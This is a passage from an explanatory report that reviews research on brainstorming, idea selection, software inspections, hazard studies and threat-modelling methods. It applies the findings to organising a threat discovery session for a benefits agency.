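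Here the organisers can look for a sincere dissenter before they appoint a devil's advocate. They list the rejected routes and ask everyone to mark, privately, any that they think could work. If each of the other eleven specialists independently has a 10% chance of doubting a given rejection, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%. The organisers ask anyone with a doubt to explain it, in writing if they would rather not face the manager. If nobody doubts a rejection, the organisers can appoint a devil's advocate or ask a language model for objections, and have the manager answer each one.

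A strategy team has to choose one plan, but a threat discovery session doesn't have to settle its disagreements. It can keep a disputed route on the list for the price of checking it, which was €300 in the earlier example. Keeping an entry whenever one doubt remains unanswered also makes dissent easier, because the dissenter doesn't have to persuade the other eleven participants.

### Specialists who already disagree

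Specialists have real disagreements, unlike experiment participants who are assigned a position, and studies of working teams suggest that such disagreements can help under some conditions. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, found that teams with more dissent from a minority produced more innovations, but only when members took a large part in decisions. *Task Conflict and Team Creativity* (2012), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of 71 project teams at an IT company. The teams that managers rated most creative had a moderate amount of disagreement about the work, especially early in a project.

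Both studies are correlational, so creative teams may just find more to disagree about. An early phase of a project can last weeks, so the second result does not support debating in the first half-hour of a session. The team members also knew each other and had to live with their decisions. Twelve specialists who meet for one afternoon have less to lose by disagreeing, but less reason to trust that a critic means well.

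Expertise makes sincere dissent more useful and easier to suppress. A payments analyst who doubts the manager's account of the helpline may know something specific about how calls change bank details. The students in Nemeth's experiments could not have had such specific knowledge about traffic. But the analyst may also assume that the manager knows better. Asking for doubts privately, before anyone defends a rejection aloud, gives her a chance to record hers.

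## Why groups discard unusual ideas when they choose

A session can keep every disputed harm route on its list, but a separate team then has to decide which to check first and may run out of time before reaching the rest. A longer list leads to a better final choice, as Osborn assumed it would, only if people can tell which of their ideas are good and are willing to pick them. For decades, researchers hardly studied whether people meet these two conditions.

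### More good ideas, but no better choices

*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared interactive and nominal groups on both generating ideas and choosing among them. Rietzschel's doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), describes the experiment in detail. Students in Amsterdam, in groups of three, generated ideas for improving teaching in their psychology department. Interactive groups then agreed on their best ideas, while each member of a nominal group chose from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility. In the table, a high-quality idea is one that scored above average on both.

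| Average per group | Nominal groups | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| High-quality ideas | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality, all ideas (1 to 5) | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality, three favourite ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility, all ideas (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility, three favourite ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Nominal groups had three times as many high-quality ideas to choose from as interactive groups, but their favourites were no better. In both kinds of group, the favourites scored about the same as the whole list, so the students would have done roughly as well choosing at random. They were still satisfied with their choices, and members of interactive groups were more satisfied than members of nominal groups.

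Members of the nominal groups never saw one another's ideas, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Two other experiments let people who had worked alone pool their ideas and choose together, with conflicting results. In Faure's 2004 experiment, each person shortlisted five favourites from the group's full list, and the group then picked three from the shortlists. Nominal groups again had more original ideas but did not choose better ones. Putman and Paulus reported in 2009 that people who had generated ideas alone did choose better than people who had talked throughout.

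Rietzschel describes a 2003 version of Putman and Paulus's study in which nominal groups chose more original ideas than interacting groups, but not more feasible ones. Both kinds of group chose equally poorly, picking five ideas that scored only 60 to 70% as high as the five best available to them. The nominal groups' advantage therefore came from having better ideas to choose from. Faure's shortlists may have removed unusual ideas before the groups could discuss them, but nobody has tested that explanation. In Girotra and colleagues' product experiment, the rankings of groups that had talked throughout were also unrelated to outside judges' ratings, and those of groups whose members had started alone matched the ratings only very weakly.

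### People recognise original ideas but do not choose them

To test whether students could tell which ideas were original, Rietzschel gave 85 of them the same 50 ideas for improving teaching and had them rate each one and choose four. As a group they could, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters, at 0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement.

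Rietzschel told half of the students to choose the "best" ideas and the other half to choose the "most creative" ones. The 50 ideas had an average originality of 2.18. Students told to choose the best ideas picked ones that averaged 1.96, which is worse than a random draw, and students told to choose the most creative picked ones that averaged 2.78. Students who said they had tried to pick the best ideas also tended to say they had looked for feasible and desirable ones. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe reported the same preference in a 2010 article, and *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* also concludes that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

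Among students who had rated all the ideas beforehand, those told to choose creative ideas made less feasible choices (2.73) than those told to choose the best ideas (3.13). Among students who chose straight away, feasibility was the same under both instructions.

The wording of the instruction affects which ideas people choose. In a smaller experiment with 30 students, those told to choose ideas that were both original and feasible did no better than those told to choose the best. Rietzschel suspects that people see the two criteria as contradictory. The word "creative" avoids this problem because the students took it to mean almost the same as "original". In a later experiment by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, reported in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, a narrow question led people to generate more creative ideas but not to choose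 more creative ones. Only the instruction to be creative did both. Giving each specialist one part of the benefits agency's process may therefore improve the list of ideas without improving the choices people make from it.

Long deliberation may also lead people to choose less original ideas. *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (University of Groningen, 2020) describes two experiments in which people who chose intuitively picked more original ideas than people who deliberated, and more original ideas than the pool's average. The intuitive choices were no more useful, however, and a quick reaction is a poor guide to whether a fraud would get past the agency's checks.

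A team told to "pick the most realistic threats" will probably choose as the students did when asked for the "best" ideas. Some of Rietzschel's students also said they had chosen ideas about problems they had met themselves, and fraud investigators may favour the frauds they have already seen. But telling the team to pick the most original routes could fill the testing schedule with ones that cannot work. The team could instead reserve some of its checks, say 5 in every 20, for the entries its members find least familiar.

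The team can also cross out bad entries instead of marking good ones. When Rietzschel had students shortlist their own ideas, those who crossed out the bad ones kept 10 on average, and those who marked the good ones kept 5.9. When the students then had to pick a single idea, neither group chose better ideas than the other. The team doesn't have to end with a single route, so the longer shortlist is already an improvement.

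### Working alone and then together

*Enhanced Motivation and Decision Making from Going Hybrid* (Ahn, van Swol and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 150 students came up with ideas for a better student backpack. Some formed hybrid groups of three, whose members worked alone for 6 minutes and then together for 12 with a trained facilitator. The others worked alone for all 18 minutes. Everyone then privately chose three ideas, with instructions to be completely critical. Each hybrid group then discussed its members' nine choices and agreed on three.

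Students who only worked alone produced more ideas than students in hybrid groups (22.9 each, against 16.9), but the hybrid students chose more useful ones. On average, 2.20 of their three private choices were rated useful, against 1.74 for those who only worked alone. Ahn and colleagues summarise this as choosing more quality ideas, but the advantage was limited to usefulness. Hybrid students did not choose a larger number of original ideas, and the number that were both useful and original was nearly the same (1.29 against 1.21).

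The discussion seems to have helped more. After it, an average of 1.89 of the hybrid groups' three ideas were both useful and original, up from about 1.3 in their private choices. Groups whose members only worked alone had no discussion, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have gained as much from one. The hybrid groups also discussed only nine ideas, all of which a member had already shortlisted. A claims assessor's unusual route could benefit from such a discussion only if she or another member had shortlisted it.

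### How expert reviewers score novel proposals

Students judging backpacks have little at stake, but experienced researchers also give novel proposals lower scores. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities.

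Reviewers in a study by Boudreau and colleagues gave higher scores to slightly novel proposals but lower scores to highly novel ones. They also scored proposals close to their own expertise lower, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and the penalty for high novelty was similar. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws in work they know well, and that reviewers misread ideas that depart from the established approach. They could not rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects, and researchers cannot assign novelty to proposals at random.

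The experts closest to a topic gave harsher scores, but they seemed to rank its proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert reviewers did, especially among the best proposals. A team ranking harm routes should therefore listen to the claims assessors about payments but not compare their raw scores with other people's. If an assessor scores the payment routes between 2 and 5, and an engineer scores the phishing routes between 4 and 7, her best route will rank below most of his, perhaps only because she is stricter. Taking the top few routes from each reviewer avoids this.

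*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) also suggests that the mix of reviewers matters. In its field experiment, 354 evaluators judged 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. Evaluators with expertise in several fields gave higher novelty ratings than single-field specialists, and similar feasibility ratings. People from adjacent fields rated the designs higher on both. The evaluators' comments suggest that they checked whether a design could work before considering how to improve it.

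The study recommends using single-field experts for the first screening, then people who span fields to spot improvements. That order suits a company choosing R&D projects. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that executives handle more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success, so a company loses little by discarding a good idea that needs work if another takes its place. The order is risky for harm routes, because screeners could reject an outsider's entry over one wrong step before a specialist can correct it.

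### Three rules for filtering harm routes

An unusual route sounds implausible to most people who read it, and the person who proposed it may be the best judge of it. Whether the group keeps the route can therefore depend on its rule for combining opinions.

Take the 40 entries that only one of the twelve specialists named, and suppose that 4 would work and 36 would not. For each entry, two of the twelve know the relevant part of the agency well. Each of these two says "this would work" about 80% of real routes and 20% of false ones. The other ten cannot tell the difference and say it about 20% of both. The organisers could use any of these rules:

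- **Majority vote:** keep a route if at least seven of the twelve say it would work.
- **Average score:** keep a route if its average score is at least 3 out of 5. The two who know the area give 5 or 1, and the others, who are less sure, give 4 or 2.
- **One qualified defender:** keep a route if at least one of the two who know the area says it would work.

| Rule | Chance of keeping a real route | Chance of keeping a false route | Real routes kept, out of 4 | False routes kept, out of 36 | Cost of checking at €300 each |
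|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0.1 | €70 |
| Average score | 22% | 2% | 0.9 | 0.9 | €520 |
| One qualified defender | 96% | 36% | 3.8 | 13.0 | €5,040 |
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 4 | 36 | €12,000 |

These figures are invented and assume that people judge independently. A majority vote removes nearly every real route because, even when both qualified people support one, five of the other ten must agree. An average keeps more of them because strong opinions count for more, but ten lukewarm scores still usually outweigh two high ones. If one qualified defender is enough to keep a route, a real one is lost only when both qualified people misjudge it, which happens 4% of the time.

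The defender rule keeps 13 false leads along with fewer than 4 real routes. Compared with the average score, it costs about €4,500 more and finds three more real routes, or roughly €1,500 for each. That is worth the money if an unlisted route would cost the agency €2 million. Checking the other 23 entries would pay off too, since it would cost about €7,000 and they have a 15% chance of containing a real route. A filter makes sense only when the reviewers don't have time to check everything. The defender rule then uses their time far better than picking entries at random, because 23% of the entries it keeps are real, compared with 10% of the whole list.

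The rule also keeps most real routes when the experts are strict. If the qualified people were as hard on their own field as Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers, and supported only 60% of real routes, the rule would keep 84% of them, compared with 36% if both people had to agree.

The rule's main weakness is that people tend to defend their own ideas. If each route's author is one of its two qualified judges and always defends it, the rule removes nothing. Barring authors from defending their own routes leaves one judge per route, and the group would then keep 3.2 real routes and 7.2 false ones. This is reasonable when a second qualified person exists, but when only the author knows the area, the ban would remove the route. It would have removed the emergency advance if only one assessor had come.

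The organisers could accept an author's defence of her idea if she names the step that makes the route work and says how a reviewer could check it. For example, a claims assessor might write, "The agency pays the advance before anyone confirms the tenancy. Compare the payment dates with the confirmation dates for last month's claims." A reviewer with no experience of benefits could follow that instruction. The organisers need to collect these notes before the specialists leave, since the ranking team may not include a claims assessor.

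## Tests with working professionals and in threat identification

Most of the experiments so far used students answering questions that had no bearing on anyone's job. Studies of company employees, software inspectors, chemical engineers and security analysts involve work closer to a threat discovery session, but they are often less well controlled, because companies rarely assign staff to two arrangements at random and pay for both.

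### Employees in brainstorming experiments

Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company (now 3M). Everyone brainstormed some problems alone and comparable problems in a group of four. According to A Learning Day's *On the 3M Brainstorming Experiment* (2013), a blog post based on Susan Cain's book *Quiet*, the men in 23 of the 24 groups produced more ideas when they worked alone. If the two arrangements were equally good, a result at least this favourable to working alone would occur about once in 670,000 experiments.

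Cain also reports that the ideas people had alone were at least as good as the groups' ideas, and that the advertising staff were no better at group work than the scientists. This is one of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe listed, so it doesn't add to their count, but it shows that the pattern is not limited to students. The task was still the kind given to students, though. One problem asked what would follow from being born with an extra thumb, and the participants' professional expertise would not have helped them answer it.

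In *Improving Human Effectiveness for Extreme-Scale Problem Solving*, Dornburg, Stevens and colleagues (2007) had employees at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States brainstorm by computer for four days, either individually or in groups. The problem came from the employees' own work, and the researchers called it "wickedly difficult". *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting* reports that the individuals produced at least as many ideas as the groups, and that their ideas scored significantly higher on quality, which included originality and feasibility.

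That conflicts with the laboratory results for large electronic groups, which seem to do better because members avoid repeating obvious ideas. A hard question may have few obvious answers, so a shared screen would prevent little repetition. If that explanation is right, the benefits agency's specialists would also gain little from typing into a shared list, at least on the routes that depend on expert knowledge.

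*Asynchronous brainstorming in an industrial setting* (Paulus and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies of employees at a high-technology company who used brainwriting, in which people exchange written ideas instead of talking. In one study, employees wrote alone and then in a group, or the other way round. In the other, they either stayed in the group for the whole session or alternated between the group and working alone. No one in either study wrote alone throughout, so the studies can't show whether exchanging written ideas works better than keeping people apart. In *Effectiveness of Group Brainstorming in Engineering Problem Solving*, Lewis, Sadosky and Connolly reviewed the evidence on that comparison before running their own experiments with executives and students. They found little solid support for the claim that groups do better than individuals whose ideas are pooled.

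### What a design firm gets from its sessions

In 1996 Robert Sutton and Andrew Hargadon published a study of IDEO, a California product design firm whose engineers brainstormed regularly. They argued that researchers who count ideas overlook most of what such sessions do for a company. At IDEO, the sessions helped the firm remember earlier design solutions, gave designers more varied work, and encouraged people to act on what they knew while still doubting it. The sessions also let engineers compete for status by showing technical skill, impressed clients, and brought in income.

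Sutton and Hargadon's study was qualitative and had no comparison firm, so it doesn't show that meetings provide these benefits better than another arrangement would. But it explains why a sensible company might keep holding meetings that produce fewer ideas. The benefits agency might likewise want its staff to learn how fraud works, and a lively meeting could be a good way to teach them.

Some of the benefits IDEO got from brainstorming become drawbacks when the ideas are dangerous. Its sessions helped staff remember old solutions, but in threat discovery the same effect would help people remember how to defraud the agency. IDEO's sessions also impressed clients, and a threat discovery session may similarly reassure a regulator whether or not it found much. Organisers who want both discovery and training can hold the training later, using fraud methods the agency has already blocked.

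### Whether inspection meetings find more defects

In a software inspection, several people look for defects in the same design or program, usually studying it alone before they meet. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s, expected inspectors to find most defects at the meeting and to use the time beforehand mainly to understand the material.

In 1993 Lawrence Votta studied inspection meetings at AT&T. The meetings added only about 4% to the defects that people had found on their own, and scheduling them delayed the work. In a 1995 study, Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students inspect requirements documents in teams of three. The meetings uncovered about 5% more defects, but the teams failed to record about 7% that a member had already found alone.

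Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio studied those losses in 2001 with more than a hundred undergraduates. Nominal teams, whose members never met, found more defects than teams that did meet. Most of the defects lost at meetings had been found by only one inspector, who may have failed to persuade the others or not bothered to try. These losses happened without the consensus rules discussed earlier, which would automatically remove any harm route that only one person had found.

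Meetings can help groups reject false defects. In 1998 Johnson and Tjahjono compared 24 groups of three, some of which met and some of which did not. Both kinds found about the same number of defects, but the groups that met rejected more false ones and took longer.

If the twelve specialists have written 60 routes separately, a 5% gain from a meeting would add 3 routes and a 7% loss would remove about 4. The organisers can keep the gain and avoid the loss by letting the discussion add entries but not delete them. If an hour's discussion costs €1,200, the 3 new routes cost €400 each, which is below the €500 that earlier seemed worth paying.

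The gain could be larger in threat discovery. Inspectors all have the document, so they seldom need each other's knowledge to notice a defect, but spotting the appeals fraud takes the knowledge of both the benefits lawyer and the machine learning engineer.

### Hazard studies and the accidents that followed

Chemical companies use hazard and operability studies, or HAZOPs, to look for ways a plant could fail. A team goes through the plant section by section and applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. The work is mostly conversation and can take weeks.

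Accidents sometimes reveal what a hazard analysis missed. In 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board criticised the earlier hazard analyses of that unit for not dealing properly with an overfilled tower.

Cases like this can't show what share of hazards such studies find. If a team lists 80 of a plant's 100 hazards and the company fixes all 80, every later accident will come from the 20 that the team missed, so a review of accidents would suggest that the study had found nothing. A plant with no recorded accidents may still have a poor list, because most missed hazards never cause an accident while anyone is keeping records. The benefits agency will have the same problem if it judges its session by the frauds it later detects, which won't be all of them.

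A fairer test is to have several teams study the same plant. In ASSURANCE, a European project that reported in 2002, seven teams separately analysed one ammonia storage facility. They largely agreed on the worst possible accidents but gave very different estimates of how often they would happen. Their agreement is reassuring about large, well-known hazards but less so about unfamiliar ones, because all seven teams could draw on decades of experience with ammonia and might all have overlooked the same thing. AI developers have no comparable experience to draw on.

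### Three methods of threat modelling

Threat modelling is the closest thing to threat discovery that organisations do routinely. Security staff and developers describe a software system and list ways somebody could attack it. In *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, Mead (2018) describes how the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared three methods.

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Participants diagram how data moves through the system and check each part for the relevant kinds of threat. For the benefits agency, they might ask how someone could impersonate a claimant on the telephone helpline, which would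 quickly lead them to think of cloned voices.

The Security Cards come from the University of Washington. Each card covers one aspect of an attack, and the cards are divided into four groups: the effect on people, and the attacker's motives, resources and methods. Participants use the cards to start a discussion.

Participants using Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, invent a detailed attacker and work out his goals, skills and possible attacks. Mead's example is "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and then failed to get a job with the local authority. He steals a control computer and radio gear, disables the alarms and releases sewage into parks and rivers. Mike is based on Vitek Boden, who did much the same in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

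More than 250 people took part, including beginners, practitioners returning to study and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the teams' threats with a set that professionals had identified.

| Method | Teams | How the teams' results compared |
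|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Very different from one team to another |
| Security Cards | 23 | Covered the most types of threat, but varied a lot between teams |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Narrowest focus, and the most consistent |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. With some methods, every team missed certain types of threat. Teams using some methods also reported many types that weren't in the professionals' set, which Mead notes could be mistakes or simply unusual. Comparing results with a reference list can't distinguish the two, which seriously limits its use for measuring the discovery of new threats.

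The Security Cards' lead may be partly due to the number of teams. Suppose any one team has a 10% chance of finding a certain type of threat, whichever method it uses. The chance that at least one team finds it is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23.

The variation between teams can help an organisation that holds several sessions, but not one that holds a single session. For example, if a system has 20 types of threat and every team finds 6, a single session finds 6 whatever the method. With a perfectly consistent method, all teams find the same 6, so five teams together still find only 6. With a method that leads each team to a random 6, five teams together would find about 17. A developer who can hold several separate sessions should therefore prefer a method that makes their results differ, provided the results are equally good, or use a different method in each session.

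Mead's team instead combined the methods into one procedure. It begins with the Security Cards and requires participants from at least three groups: the system's users or buyers, its engineers, and security experts. Participants are told not to exclude ideas that seem unlikely or illogical while they brainstorm, but the next step is to discard attackers who seem unlikely or who have no realistic means of attack. This shortens the work, but it relies on people's judgement, and in the experiments on choosing ideas, people tended to prefer familiar ones. Handing out the cards at the start also risks narrowing participants' ideas, as other people's examples do. Participants could avoid this by writing down ideas alone first.

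### How much student teams miss

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured what teams overlook. In the first two years of their study, 41 master's students in computer science, working in ten teams of three to five, applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of common threats arranged in twelve trees. Each team started in a four-hour laboratory session and had about ten days to finish. Two security experts marked the reports separately and disagreed on less than 4% of the threats.

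| Per team | Correct threats | Threats overlooked | Incorrect threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the fewest correct | 8 | 52 | 7 |
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Team with the most correct | 53 | 2 | 15 |

On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats that applied. Scandariato and colleagues repeated the exercise in a third year with 16 students and a system that already had some security controls. Those teams were correct on 76% of the threats they listed and found 31% of the threats that applied.

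The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and at the final exams they still did not realise how many threats they had missed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's work on fault trees would predict this. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them (the correlation was 0.81), so difficulty may be a better sign of a thorough search than feeling finished. The time a team spent was unrelated to the number of correct threats it found.

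Longer lists were about as accurate as shorter ones. The two longest had 68 and 43 entries, of which 78% and 88% were correct, while the other eight lists averaged 80%. This fits the idea that the share of good ideas stays roughly constant as people produce more, although ten teams are too few to settle it.

Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue the students had with them, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. Missing two-thirds of the threats was therefore partly a failure to work through a list rather than a failure of imagination. The teams' reports suggested that the number of applicable threats had overwhelmed them. The study provides a good deal of evidence about thoroughness but almost none about finding threats that nobody has written down.

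In the two categories with the most omissions, the experts did not notice any particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If different teams forget different threats, pooling their lists should help a lot. If each team had an independent 36% chance of finding any given threat, two teams would together find 59% of the threats, and five would find 89%. Only about a fifth of the threats on two teams' combined list would have been found by both. As with the usability evaluators, pooling would help less if some threats are much easier to find than others.

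The students found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour of searching. At that rate, twelve specialists working for three hours would find about 65, close to the 60 routes in the running example. The comparison is loose because the students had ten days and could adapt threats from a catalogue.

In the third year, the students also wrote down security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that the system could tell who its users were, although the instructions asked them to address that question. Afterwards, they considered how the system should prove its identity to customers and how to detect attackers who guess passwords. So a set of categories can lead people to think about issues they would have skipped. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because it comes from four teams with no comparison group.

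### A replication with pairs

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared applying STRIDE to each part of a diagram with applying it to each exchange between parts. The 45 master's students worked on a home monitoring system in 22 teams, nearly all pairs. The original experiment had 110 students in teams of roughly four or five, and gave them about four hours instead of two.

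| Average per team | Earlier, by part | Earlier, by exchange | Replication, by part | Replication, by exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Share of entries that were correct | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants in the share of correct entries or in threats per hour. Mbaka and Tuma attribute the lower totals in the replication to its smaller teams. However, the pairs found more correct threats per person. Dividing the hourly figures by team size gives 1.2 to 1.8 correct threats per person per hour for the pairs and about 0.7 to 1.1 for the larger teams.

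The results don't show whether waiting to speak caused the difference. Four people working in separate rooms would also list some of the same threats, so removing duplicates would lower their output per person too. The pairs also had less time, and people tend to find the easy threats first. To test for blocking, the researchers would have needed to have students work alone and then pool their lists.

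The share of correct entries was low partly because the researchers counted an entry as false if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if it named a suitable threat. One pair submitted 70 entries, of which 63 counted as false. This is another reason to collect the specialists' explanations before they leave.

### Professionals analysing real systems

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) is a case study in which two teams of professionals each had six hours to analyse an app that updates the software in vehicles. Each team had a facilitator, security expertise and someone who knew the system well. The team of three listed threats and then ranked them. The team of four first decided which parts of the system mattered most and then looked only for threats to those.

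The team that set its priorities first found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out the attacks in more detail. The other team found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. The teams did not differ in threats found per hour. Only one team used each method, so the result could be due to the people as much as the method, but it shows the trade-off organisers should expect. Starting with priorities concentrates effort on what people already consider important. Each emergency advance is small, so a team that began by choosing the agency's most valuable assets might never look at the advances.

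Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York*, studied 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. After an hour of group training, each person spent an hour analysing their own work using a method called Center of Gravity. They identified the asset that everything else depends on, what would make it fail and who could cause it to fail. An interviewer repeated back what each person said but contributed no ideas.

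The staff produced 147 different defensive measures, 64% of them new to the organisation, and identified new threats in eight areas. Over the following 120 days, measures they had designed blocked 541 attempted intrusions, stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three vulnerable web servers. Few studies of idea generation have produced results like these. The study shows that specialists working individually on the part of the organisation they know best can find real, unaddressed weaknesses. But it had no comparison group, so the same people might have found as much in a meeting, and nobody knows what they missed.

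The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, energy and transport. A typical session at these organisations includes developers, a product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. Security incident responders rarely attend because they lack the time, although two interviewees thought they would be especially useful.

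Sessions usually end when no new threats come up or when the group has covered every part of the system. The first rule relies on people's sense that they have run out of ideas, which misled them in laboratory experiments. Interviewees also said that teams lose interest when a session is long or when one or two people dominate it. One reported that teams shown worked examples end up "regurgitating the exact same thing that you told them". This is consistent with the experiments on fixation, though it is one person's impression.

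Many interviewees cared more about the process than the resulting list of threats, because the process teaches developers to think about security. IDEO's sessions served similar purposes. Practitioners who hold sessions mainly to teach have less reason to object if a conversation produces fewer threats, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of good coverage.

Verreydt and colleagues also heard warnings about making the exercise compulsory. One interviewee expected that, under compliance requirements, teams "will just not write stuff down anymore". If that is right, regulators who ask AI developers to list the ways their systems could cause harm could receive shorter, more cautious lists. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but it fits the evidence that people produce fewer ideas when they expect outsiders to judge them.

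Another branch of the field starts with the people at risk instead of the system. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to groups such as journalists, activists and refugees. These researchers treat the people they study as the experts on their own risks. They stress long preparation and broad questions, and describe the work as emotionally demanding.

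For the benefits agency, this would mean talking to claimants over weeks, which a three-hour session can't replace. A disabled claimant might explain that a relative handles all her letters, which would suggest routes that none of the twelve specialists would think of. The organisers could gather such accounts beforehand and give them to the specialists after the first round of writing.

### How the field evidence compares with the laboratory

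The laboratory findings that matter most for threat discovery have received very unequal attention outside it.

| Laboratory finding | Closest evidence from the field | Does it agree? |
|---|---|---|
| People who talk in a group list fewer ideas than the same number working alone | 3M employees on everyday questions; student software inspectors | Yes, but nobody has tested it in threat modelling |
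| Large electronic groups beat people working separately | Sandia employees on a problem from their own work | No |
| People think their lists are more complete than they are | Students using STRIDE | Yes |
| Separate people or teams find different things | Students using STRIDE; the Software Engineering Institute's teams | Yes |
| Groups drop ideas that only one person has | Student software inspectors | Yes |
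| Examples narrow the search | One Dutch practitioner's account | Yes, but only as an impression |
| Later ideas are more original; anonymity brings out more criticism; sincere dissent works better than an appointed critic | None of the studies in this section tested these | Unknown |

The largest gap is that most threat-modelling studies don't compare teams with the pooled lists of people working alone, which is the comparison that started research on group idea generation. They put people in teams because practitioners work in teams, and they compare methods, such as STRIDE with the Security Cards, or one version of STRIDE with another. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) plans an experiment in which students look for threats individually, but it does so to compare participants by gender, education and nationality.

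The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask teams of four who talk and sets of four who work alone to identify threats to the home monitoring system, with the same time and reference list. They would then remove duplicates and count the valid threats, judging entries outside the reference list one by one, because a threat discovery session most needs to find threats that are not on the list.
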